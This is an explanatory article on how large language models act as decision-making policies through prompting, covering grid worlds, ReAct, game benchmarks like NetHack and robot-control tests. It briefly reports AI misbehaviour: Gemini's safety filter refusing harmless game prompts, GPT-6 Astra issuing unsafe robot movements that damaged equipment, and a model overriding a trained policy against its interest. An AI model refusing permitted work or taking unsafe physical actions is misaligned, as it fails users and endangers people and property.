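# In-context learning as a way for large language models to make decisions

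## How a prompt becomes a way of choosing actions

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from material in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The weights are the numbers inside the network that are set during training. The context is everything the model takes in before it produces its next output, and the same weights can produce quite different behaviour in different contexts.

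Most people use large language models to answer questions, but the same setup can make decisions. A program describes a situation in the prompt, takes the model's next output as an action, carries it out, and puts the result into the next prompt. Researchers have run models this way in text games, simulated kitchens, online shops and code repositories, and more recently on robot arms. The approach is attractive because a new task needs only a new prompt.

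### A grid world in text

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its numerical score by trial and error. A grid world, a toy maze made of characters, can illustrate them all. The prompt below is invented, but it follows the layout that Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) used in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* for a family of mazes called MiniGrid.

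A prompt can have a language model choose actions by describing a task, the symbols that represent its state, and the actions allowed. For example, a prompt can ask the model to steer an agent through a small grid to G in few steps. It explains that W is a wall, a dot is an empty cell, and the agent appears as `>`, `v`, `<` or `^`, pointing the way it faces. The available actions are turn left, turn right and forward, and the prompt asks the model to reply in JSON with one action and a short reason.

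Steps so far: none

Grid now:
WWWWW
W>..W
W...W
WG..W
WWWWW
```

A sensible reply is `{"action": "turn right", "reason": "G is below and the agent faces right"}`. The program picks out the action, turns the agent, and sends a second prompt:

```
You steer an agent through a small grid. Bring it to G in few steps.
W is a wall and a dot is an empty cell.
The agent appears as >, v, < or ^, pointing the way it faces.
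Actions: turn left, turn right, forward.
Reply in JSON with one action and a short reason.
```

Steps so far:
1. turn right (reward 0)

Grid now:
WWWWW
Wv..W
W...W
WG..W
WWWWW
```

This time the reply is `{"action": "forward", "reason": "G is straight ahead"}`. One more "forward" brings the agent to G, the program issues a reward of 1, and the attempt ends.

The **state** is the full situation at one moment: where the walls and G are, where the agent stands and which way it faces. An **observation** is what the model sees of the state. An **action** is one of the three permitted moves, and a **reward** is a number measuring how good an action or an attempt was. An **episode** is one attempt from start to finish, and a **trajectory** is the record of its observations and actions. The **control interface** is the program between the model and the maze, which determines what the model sees and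 which actions it can issue.

In this maze the observation shows the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current one and the action, so the problem is a Markov decision process. Often the observation leaves out part of the state, and the problem is then called partially observable. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) uses BabyAI, a grid world where the agent gets a mission such as "go to the purple ball" and a description of only the area around it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid where the agent knows its own coordinates but cannot see the goal, and only a reward reveals where it is. The agent has to use its past there, because the current observation is not enough to decide what to do.

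An episode's total reward is usually a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Fernandes and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a discount of 0.9. The three-step solution above therefore scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a less direct one that takes ten steps scores about 0.39.

### What goes into the policy

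A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. For the small maze it could be a table with 32 rows, one for each of the eight cells other than G and each of the four directions. A language model holds no such table. It works out the row it needs when the prompt arrives, so the policy looks like this:

π(a | g, D, E, h, o; θ)

This is the probability of action a given the instruction g, any demonstrations D, any material E from earlier episodes, the interaction history h of the current episode, and the current observation o. The weights θ are frozen, so only the terms before the semicolon can change between calls. In the second prompt above, g is the first five lines, h is the line about turning right, o is the grid, and D and E are empty.

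Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, write robot control in nearly the same form, with images and joint positions as the observation. They keep the demonstrations strictly apart from the model's record of its own run, since the first stays fixed through an episode and the second grows with every action. The usual names for kinds of prompting say which slots hold something:

| Kind of prompting | Demonstrations D | Earlier episodes E | Interaction history h |
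|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | empty | empty | usually grows during the episode |
| Few-shot | a handful of trajectories | empty | usually grows during the episode |
| Reflective | empty or a handful | written self-criticism, from the second attempt on | usually grows during the episode |
| In-context reinforcement learning | usually empty | earlier attempts with their rewards | usually grows during the episode |

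Every prompt includes the instruction and the current observation. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no demonstrations, but it can include history. Yang and colleagues compared three such prompts, one with only the current state, one that added past states and actions, and one that also added rewards. The reflective row covers methods in which the model writes down what went wrong and reads it on the next attempt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, class these as feedback at the time of use, because the text changes later outputs without changing the weights.

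History also takes up space in the prompt, and designers differ on how much of it to keep. The standard BabyAI agent that Fernandes and colleagues used as their baseline keeps its last 16 steps in the prompt. Their own agent keeps only a short plan, which it rewrites at each step, so its prompt stays the same length however long the episode runs.

### Why a text predictor can choose actions

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, treat writing text as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The probability of the reply "turn right" is the probability of "turn" times the probability of "right" after "turn". Once the control interface has fixed which phrases count as moves, those probabilities are a policy for the maze. Interfaces restrict the moves in different ways.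 Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, allow only action tokens and take the most probable one, while Liu and colleagues let the model call a single function and have ordinary code check the numbers before the robot moves.

Any language model can be treated as a policy, a way of choosing actions, even if it chooses badly. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests why the likely next words might also be a good move. People wrote the training text to achieve something, so predicting their next words well requires inferring their goals. The model infers properties of the agent likely to have produced the text, and those inferences shape how it continues the text. After a prompt that sets out a maze and asks for a short route, the natural continuation is the move of somebody solving the maze. Andreas makes the claim only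 in a narrow sense and calls the models of 2022 error-prone.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion, and adds that fine-tuning on human feedback especially improves a model's ability to act on an instruction given without examples. A current model's weights are frozen during use, but they have already been trained a good deal to follow instructions.

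This account leaves out the work of finding the right move. The person whose move the model predicts would have looked at the grid and counted cells, and the model has to do that work somewhere to predict the *right* move. Much of the later research tries to give the model room to do it.

### From GPT-3 to household plans

Steering a model by examples in the prompt became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it a task description, some worked examples and one unfinished example, which it completed by predicting what came next. They called this few-shot when the prompt held as many examples as would fit (typically 10 to 100), one-shot when it held one and zero-shot when it held none. The tasks included translation and three-digit arithmetic, where an example takes a line or two. A trajectory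 is much longer, so in decision-making "few-shot" tends to mean a handful of examples, and prompts with tens or hundreds are called many-shot. Brown and colleagues took no position on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (January 2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues asked whether a large language model could turn "make breakfast" into steps like opening the fridge and taking out the milk. They used GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for code, in a simulated home with 42 basic actions. Their prompt included one solved task, so "zero-shot" in the title meant only that the model had not been trained on the job. Brown and colleagues had already warned that the term was ambiguous in this way.

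The plans read well, but the simulator often could not execute them because steps like "microwave the chocolate milk" matched none of its actions. Huang and colleagues therefore had a second language model find the permitted action closest in meaning to each step, and they put that action into the prompt before asking for the next one. This raised the share of plans the simulator could execute from 18% to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less sensible.

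The planner still received no feedback from the simulator. Some tests deliberately use this format. The planning prompt in *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), for example, gives the coordinates of every object in a room and asks for the complete list of moves in one reply. A plan made without feedback fails as soon as something unexpected happens, and two robot systems from 2022 began to address this. In SayCan, a language model proposed actions and a second model, which could see the scene, re-ranked them. Inner Monologue added reports from the environment to the prompt.

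### The ReAct loop

In October 2022, *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, combined that feedback with free-form written reasoning. Its policy is π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) lists every observation and action so far. *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions from A, the moves that the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from L, called a "thought", does not affect the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that the model's next choice can depend on it.

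In each turn of the loop, the model reads the context, may write a thought, and then writes an action. The program carries out the action and adds the resulting observation to the context, which the model reads in full on the next turn. A transcript in *LangSuitE* (2024) shows what the thoughts are for. An agent looking for a red box sees nothing ahead, tries to move, and gets a message that an obstacle is in the way. In its next thought, it infers from these two observations that it must be standing at the border and should look around. It then turns right and sees the box. Neither observation contained that conclusion, so without the thought, the model would have had to reach it silently while producing the next action.

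Yao and colleagues give an opposite example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where a model that wrote only actions kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

The ReAct experiments used PaLM-540B with frozen weights and between one and six demonstrations in the prompt. People wrote the demonstrations by doing the task and typing their thoughts alongside. For questions that needed Wikipedia, a thought came before every action. Episodes in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, can run past 50 steps, so there the thoughts were sparse and the model decided when to write one. It used them to split up the goal, keep track of what was finished, or guess where an object was likely to be. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's success, and attributes it to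 demonstrations that closely resembled the test tasks.

The loop is still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes it with tool calls as the actions. In the coding agent that Tayal and colleagues use as their running example, the action is a patch or a test run and the observation is the error message. Newer models also reason at length without being shown how. The model that Fernandes and colleagues used produced more text than it read on their hardest BabyAI task.

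### Copying a demonstrator and learning from reward

Suppose G in the small maze is invisible but stays in the same place from one episode to the next. A prompt might include a demonstration such as "turn right, forward, forward, finished", which the model can copy without needing a reward. If the agent starts in another corner, copying the moves will fail, and the model has to work out from the demonstration where G must be. Either way, someone who could already do the task had to supply the demonstration, and there is no reason to expect copying alone to do better than the demonstrator did.

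In-context reinforcement learning replaces the demonstration in the prompt with the model's own earlier attempts and their rewards, so the model can also make use of failures. If "forward, forward, turn right" scored 0, the model has to treat that attempt as evidence of where G is not, try something else, and repeat what worked once an attempt scores 1. Song and colleagues make the same distinction: learning from demonstrations needs an expert's answers as labels, while their method needs only a number after each attempt. That number has to come from a trustworthy scorer, and the model has to be able to make enough attempts.

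The terms are not quite settled. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) count imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning, so a paper with "in-context reinforcement learning" in its title may be about imitation or about learning from rewards.

### Transformers trained to learn in context

A second line of research is easy to confuse with prompting because it uses much of the same vocabulary. It also uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, but deliberately trains them to improve from their context.

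Laskin and colleagues call their version Algorithm Distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first poor attempts to its later competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of that record long enough to span several episodes. Because the actions improve over the course of the record, predicting them accurately requires a slightly better policy than the one in the context. The trained network improves in the same way on a new task, with its weights fixed. The researchers also trained a comparison network on expert trajectories alone, which contain no improvement to imitate, and it did poorly on their simplest test.

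*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, without learning records. Each training example contains a set of interactions from a task, a state from that task, and the best action in that state as the label. In a new task, the set starts empty and fills with the network's own episodes. Early on, there are too few interactions to identify the best action, so the network spreads its probability over several. Sampling from that distribution makes it explore, even though it was not trained to.

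Song and colleagues note that most work on in-context reinforcement learning uses small networks of this sort, trained from scratch on games or robotics. These networks learn from a family of tasks in the same fixed format of states, actions and rewards as the test. A general language model has not been trained this way, so if it improves when its prompt includes past scores, that ability is a by-product of other training. Success with Algorithm Distillation is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-3 or its successors will respond to a list of rewards. Zhang and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They fine-tune a pre-trained language model on trajectories of optimal play from many tasks, then freeze it and give it a few demonstrations from an unseen task.

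## Acting without any demonstrations

Without a demonstration in the prompt, a model has only the instruction, the list of permitted actions and what it observes during the episode. Any other knowledge it needs, such as what tends to happen to people who eat rotten food or how to pick up scissors, has to come from its training.

### What the model has to work with

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, November 2024) uses a typical zero-shot prompt. The benchmark consists of six games that reinforcement learning researchers already used, including BabyAI, a grid world, and NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The prompt opens with the rules and a list of actions, each described in a few words, such as "eat: eat something" (Epoch AI, *BALROG*). The model then receives one observation at a time as text. In BabyAI, for example, it might read that a key is one step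 to its right and two steps ahead. The prompt includes the last 16 observations.

If the model replies with an invalid action, the program tells it so, makes a default move instead (such as going north or doing nothing) and logs the error. The model has to judge from the results whether a valid move was good.

The prompts in *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) leave out even the rules. The chess prompts give the position and sometimes the legal moves, so without demonstrations the model has to know from training what chess is and what counts as winning. Memorised solutions are little use in either benchmark, because BALROG's games generate new levels each time and *LMAct* starts every test from a position that its demonstrations do not contain.

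### Good advice and bad play

BALROG scores every game from 0 to 100. In BabyAI an episode scores either 0 or 100, while in NetHack the score depends on how deep into the dungeon the character gets and how much experience it gains. The best average in 2024 was 32.64%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o was just behind. Models did passably in the simple games and very badly in the hard ones, and the top score in NetHack was 1.57%, from o1-preview. The Gemini models scored zero on the text adventure TextWorld because Google's software flagged harmless prompts as unsafe.

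The models often failed to apply their knowledge when playing. In NetHack, they would leave the dungeon shortly after starting, which immediately ends the game, even though they correctly described this consequence when asked in a separate conversation. They could also identify rotten food as potentially deadly, but kept dying from eating it. Some died of overeating even though the prompt warned against it. Paglieri and colleagues called this a "knowing-doing gap".

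Models had the same problem with chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that leading models could discuss the game in expert detail but nearly always lost to the chess program Stockfish, even at its weakest level and with its search further reduced. GPT-4o did best but still lost most of its games. Ruoss and colleagues borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between know-how and knowledge that a person can state.

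One plausible reason a model walks into a danger it can explain is that the game lacks the cue a direct question provides. Asking "What happens if you eat rotten food?" is almost enough to make the model recall the relevant text. In the game, the model may read only that its character is hungry and that there is something edible on the floor, and it has to think of rot on its own, perhaps hundreds of moves into an episode. Paglieri and colleagues also suspected that having to produce a move limits how much computation a model can do first. Consistent with this, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did almost three times as well in NetHack as its closest rival. But its score was still very low, and a lack of computation doesn't easily explain the failure to heed the prompt's warning about overeating.

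### The same games two years later

As of September 2026, many models still played NetHack poorly in the standard setup. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with prompts modelled on BALROG's. When a model had to choose every low-level command itself, the average NetHack score was 0.69%. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 3% of episodes.

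The researchers then changed the list of actions and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Instead of single commands, the model could call any of 78 short programs, such as `explore` and `fight_melee`. Each program carried out a series of moves and returned control to the model when it finished or when something unexpected happened, such as the character losing health. GPT-5 now reached the fourth level in 84% of episodes. The average score across the 14 models rose to 1.98%, which is still far from winning. The average cost of an episode fell from $4.35 to $0.59 because the models made far fewer decisions.

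GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that same month, did win. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that it finished the game on September 21, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny had spent months building software to help models play and had expected the win to come from a carefully handmade interface, but Astra wrote the interface itself. It sent moves in batches, used helper code for the tedious parts and kept notes in files. It could also consult references, including the game's source code. The result is therefore not a BALROG score and can't be compared with the 1.57% of 2024, but it does show that a language model can win the benchmark's hardest game.

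Leading models have also improved at the card game Slay the Spire, going within months from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). At the hardest setting they win up to 20%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that are meant to be unfamiliar, so knowledge of a particular game doesn't help much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% when it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserves its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester.

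In games, the gap between what models can describe and what they can do has therefore narrowed a lot, at least for the strongest models. Much of the gain came from the setup around the model, meaning the moves it can make and the notes it can keep, and robots are a harder test of both.

### GPT-6 Astra on 42 robot tasks

RoboDojo is a benchmark for two-armed tabletop robots. Its public leaderboard lists 40 policies trained specifically for robot control. Many of them are vision-language-action models, networks that learn from robot recordings to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general language model could do the same job by running GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks in simulation. They used no trained network between the model and the robot and did no robot-specific training for the test.

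The prompt opens with a description of the robot, including where its axes point, how high the table is and how far the arms reach. The official instruction follows, with a short description of the task and its scoring. In the `general_pickup` task, for example, the robot has to find the named object among several and lift it at least 10 cm. At every turn the model gets three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist, and 14 numbers for the position, angle and opening of the two grippers. The prompt keeps all the text from the episode but only the two latest sets of images.

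The model responds with one of two commands. `give_up` ends the episode. `move_eef` sets a new target position for the gripper and needs only the numbers that should change, so a small sideways correction takes a single number. Ordinary code then checks the target, calculates the joint movements and executes them. If the target is out of reach, the model gets an error message and the arms don't move. Otherwise, the next observation includes how far the gripper is from its target, for instance 20 mm.

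The model has no command for "pick up" or "insert", and it gets no depth readings or object coordinates, so it has to estimate positions in metres from the pictures. An episode ends after at most 100 calls to the model, and often sooner because the simulator has its own step limit.

Astra completed 472 of 2,100 episodes, a success rate of 22.48%, and its progress score was 28.97. That put it above all 40 trained policies. The best of them, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34% and a progress score of 24.90. With the same commands and the same code, GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%, though DeepSeek-Flash had only 10 episodes per task instead of 50. A usable interface was clearly not enough to make a language model a good robot policy. The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of task:

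| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (follow varied instructions in words or pictures) | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% | 6.25% |
| Generalization (standard and randomised scenes) | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
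| Average success rate | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% | 1.92% |

Astra's lead comes from tasks where the hard part is understanding what to do. It arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which requires precise movement and little interpretation, while DM0.5 succeeded in 59.3% of episodes. Astra built a tower in only 2% of episodes, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy, and in one failure it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block.

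A robot task based on a tile game gives another example of the knowing-doing gap. In one recorded episode, Astra correctly identified the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task in 50 episodes. One trained policy completed it 90% of the time.

The comparison with the 40 policies isn't entirely even. The language models received descriptions of the tasks and the scoring, and Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the trained policies with equivalent text. They used one simulator and one random seed, and they could not rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark. These limitations make the lead of three percentage points uncertain. The 25-fold gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be due to chance, and both models had the same information.

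The team stopped testing Astra on physical robots after it repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a full success, in which a robot stacked bowls. These trials are only what remained after the safety stop cut testing short, so 1 in 33 is not a fair estimate of Astra's ability on real robots. Failures on real robots can also break equipment, unlike failures in a simulator, and a success rate doesn't measure that damage.

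### Anthropic's tests with four kinds of control

In July 2026, two months before the RoboDojo results, Anthropic published a study that varied the interface on purpose. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve models control over simulated toys, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm, plus a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Depending on the test, a model could

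- choose low-level actions such as motor forces at every step (direct control)
- write a Python program that did the controlling
- train a controller of its own by reinforcement learning
- give high-level commands to a policy that somebody else had already trained.

The arm had to do 40 kitchen-style tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of episodes, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models more often reached and touched the object before failing. When the models could instead supervise MolmoAct, a trained vision-language-action model, their success rates rose substantially.

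Oddly, all of them did worse than MolmoAct by itself. Mythos Preview did worse than some weaker Claude models because it kept overruling MolmoAct when it shouldn't have. Mythos Preview's judgement was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, where it solved a good share.

Direct control was harder still with legged robots. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote good programs for balancing the four-legged robot but did far worse when they ran the motors themselves. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Part of the difficulty is speed, because balancing in real time takes about 83 decisions a second and current models make fewer than one. Berman and colleagues paused the legged-robot simulator while the model was working, so their results are closer to an upper bound on the models' performance than to what would happen on a real robot.

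Letting a model reason for longer made little difference in most of these tests and sometimes hurt performance, unlike in NetHack, where o1-preview improved. Longer reasoning helps more when the model lacks a plan than when it can't judge distances, such as how far away a plate is.

### Language models at the top of the robot ranking

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on November 23, ranks two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, first and second in an index that combines several robot benchmarks. Every policy built specifically for robots ranks below them. Each 400-point lead on the index multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the top policy of October 2024, are about 100 to 1.

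Practical results are less impressive so far. On a benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use. Most of that goes to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the model would finish nine in ten within a year, which would bring the cost per completed task down to about that of one attempt. This projection extrapolates from less than three months of data.

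Playground believes that the laboratories now fine-tune their models for robot use, because some newer models control robots better than their coding ability predicts. Language models in the index usually control a robot by writing code, so a model's robot rating ought to follow its coding ability. Across 21 language models it mostly does, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and checked the newer ones against it. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which is about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 190 points higher. Also accounting for general intelligence scores hardly changed this. Two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, stayed close to the trend.

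So something besides coding skill improved in the two leaders. Fine-tuning on robot tasks would explain it, but so would better vision or spatial reasoning from general training, and Playground acknowledges that public results can't determine the cause. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its models' progress with robot dogs had emerged from general scaling, not from a concerted effort on robotics. That statement covers models up to Claude Opus 4.7, but not Fable 5.2.

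### What "zero-shot" would still mean

Researchers have used "zero-shot" both for a prompt without demonstrations and for a model with no training on the task. The two senses usually overlap enough that the distinction doesn't matter. But a model fine-tuned on a million robot episodes and then prompted without demonstrations would be zero-shot only in the first sense.

Whether a model was trained on robot control affects what its score shows, even if the prompt is identical. If a general model with no robot training beats 40 purpose-built policies, then knowledge from text and images is surprisingly useful in the physical world. If the laboratory trained the model on robot control first, the same score shows that one large trained policy beat 40 smaller ones, which would be a good engineering result but a less surprising one.

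Zhang and colleagues' carefully worded rule excludes robot-specific fine-tuning done *for this evaluation*, but it can't exclude any that OpenAI did earlier. They also note that a language model fine-tuned to turn robot observations into actions would count as a vision-language-action model, the category Astra was competing against.

Playground's argument casts doubt mainly on the November leaders rather than the September result, because GPT-6 Astra is one of the older models that set the trend. For the November leaders, it would be safer to say "no demonstrations in the prompt" and treat their training history as unknown unless the developer discloses it. Tests on robots and command formats that no laboratory could have practised on would also help, for the same reason that ARC-AGI-3 uses games meant to be new.

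### Three explanations of failure

A model may fail to insert a tube because it lacks physical knowledge (how hard to push, what happens when a tube catches the rim), misjudges where the tube is, or gives commands that are too crude for the job. Zhang and colleagues lean towards missing physical knowledge, and describe errors in lifting height, approach angle and the timing of corrections. They acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations, but other results can to some extent.

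The evidence is most direct for the interface, because researchers have changed it while keeping the model the same. Replacing single commands with short programs took GPT-5 from 3% to 84% on one NetHack milestone. Models that can't control a robot dog's motors directly can write a program that keeps it on its feet. This suggests that they can write down some of the relevant physics but can't apply it one motor command at a time. In the NetHack experiment, though, Cupiał and colleagues supplied some know-how along with the new interface, because the 78 programs contain a good deal of their human authors' skill at the game.

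There is also evidence that the interface is not the whole problem. On the kitchen tasks, MolmoAct gets camera images similar to the language models', issues the same seven-number commands, and does far better, so the command format is good enough for a network that has learned to use it. On RoboDojo, Astra and GPT-5.5 shared an interface, but their results differed 25-fold. That interface may still limit both models, since `move_eef` can't express a movement that needs constant small adjustments under contact, such as working a tube into a tight hole.

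Berman and colleagues tested an aid to perception by putting a small red cross on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the cross and query which object was under it and how far away that object was. With this aid, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. On the walking robots, the most reliable aid was a compass reading in degrees. A full depth map, which contains more information than either, made hardly any difference. The models seem to have needed a few exact facts about position that they could not extract from an image.

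Older Claude models even did better when a written description replaced the image. The reverse was true of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so vision has improved, but the models can still misjudge what they see. A real robot dog controlled by Opus 4.6 walked into a small trash can that the model had just judged to be safely off to the left.

GPT-6 Astra also depends on its cameras. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only the view from one wrist camera in eight `general_pickup` scenes it had previously solved, it solved three. The sample is small, and the test shows how Astra performs with less information, not whether it makes good use of all three cameras.

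Missing physical knowledge is the hardest explanation to test, because it tends to be whatever is left after ruling out the other two. Missing facts don't explain the NetHack deaths, since the models gave the right answers when asked. For robots, the best evidence comes from tasks where perception hardly matters. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball game in which the model uses flippers to keep a ball in the air, and sensor readings give it nearly everything it needs to know. All the models did poorly when they chose each action themselves, but the newer ones did much better when they could write a controller.

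Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed two thirds of its kitchen episodes. Some of those failures may well come from poor predictions of how objects behave when a gripper touches them. To test this, researchers would have to give a model exact object positions and a command format that suits it, and see which tasks it still fails.

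## What a model takes from a demonstration

A demonstration is an expert's trajectory placed in the prompt as an example. It can supply some of the know-how that a model would otherwise need to have learned in training, from formatting details such as where to put brackets to strategies for winning a game.

### From an expert's run to the next action

The expert's run must first be put into a form the model can read. In LMAct, a benchmark that tests this kind of imitation, Ruoss and colleagues write each step as an observation followed by an action. The observation can be text, a board drawn in characters or an image. In the prompt, they tell the model that it is good at identifying a policy from demonstrations, list the expert's episodes, and then introduce the current situation. The current episode follows in the same layout and ends with an observation that has no action yet. The model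 continues the text, and the program takes whatever follows "Action:" as the model's action.

The lines below are invented, but they follow that layout for a grid world where the observation gives two positions, row first.

```
Observation: {'player': [2, 4], 'target': [4, 3]} Action: down
Observation: {'player': [3, 4], 'target': [4, 3]} Action: down
Observation: {'player': [4, 4], 'target': [4, 3]} Action: left

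This is the current situation:
Observation: {'player': [6, 2], 'target': [5, 3]}
```

The expert went down twice and left once. The new episode calls for moves up and right, which the example doesn't contain, but a model could still take four things from it:

| What the demonstration conveys | In this example | Where else the model could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | one lower-case word | the instruction, or a list of legal actions |
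| Meaning of each action | "down" adds one to the row number | a description, or trying it out |
| Order of the steps | down, down, left | a written plan |
| Mapping from state to action | move so that the two positions get closer | training, if the task is familiar |

The format and the meanings of the actions stay the same from episode to episode. The order of the steps helps only if the new episode is similar to the old one. Here, repeating "down, down, left" would take the agent further from the target. The mapping from positions to actions works from any starting position, and a model that has learned it has learned the expert's policy. To find out which of these a model uses, researchers can corrupt one and keep the rest, or test the model where only one would help.

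### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn the mapping from state to action from the examples in a prompt. They used text classification and multiple-choice questions, where the "state" is a text such as a review and the "action" is a label such as "positive". Each prompt contained 16 examples, either with correct labels or with labels chosen at random from the permitted set. If the models had been learning the mapping from the examples, random labels should have made their answers much worse. Across six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

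Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Showing only the texts or only the labels, without pairing them, was about as bad as showing no examples, or worse. The models could already recognise a positive review, so the examples mainly showed them the kind of text, the allowed answers and the format.

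Min and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may not work on a task whose mapping the model did not pick up in training. That would be a serious limit for decision-making, because a model's training data may include a great deal about reviews and very little about the joint angles of a walking robot. But their experiments covered only classification and multiple choice, and they warned that artificial tasks might rely more on correct labels. Some of their own datasets were exceptions, including one on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. They also cite a later study in which reversed labels lowered performance substantially. Models that ignored the mapping would have done equally well with reversed labels, so these models must have used it to some extent.

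### Patterns without meaning

A test of whether a model can learn a mapping from the prompt alone needs a task that the model can't already answer from its training. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) give an example in which "5 3 0" becomes "3 5", "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", and the model has to say what "4 8 5" becomes. The rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third, which nothing about the digits themselves suggests, so the right answer is "8 4".

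Mirchandani and colleagues mainly tested models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the model has to supply the missing half of another pair. The best model, a successor of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, solved 85 of 800 puzzles. When the researchers replaced the digits in the grids with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, turning each grid into a string of unrelated word fragments, it still solved 44 on average. The puzzles may have been in its training data, so the researchers also generated new ones from simple rules such as reversing or repeating a sequence. On these, accuracy fell from 75% with ordinary symbols to 58% with random ones.

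A model can infer a mapping from examples even when it hasn't learned a meaning for the symbols, though familiar symbols help. This doesn't contradict the result with random labels, because models that can already sort reviews have little need to infer the rule from 16 examples.

How the examples were written as text also mattered. Many language models had scored near zero on these puzzles when the prompt wrote a row of cells as "8686", because the software that splits text into tokens could merge two cells into one token, hiding a pattern that a person reading the prompt could see. Separating the cells fixed this.

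Mirchandani and colleagues also tried the method on movement. They turned a person's demonstration of a wiping motion into a sequence of numbers and had a model extend it. In other experiments they attached a reward to each trajectory and asked the model for a better one. They considered the approach too slow and expensive for real robots at the time.

### Walking by continuing numbers

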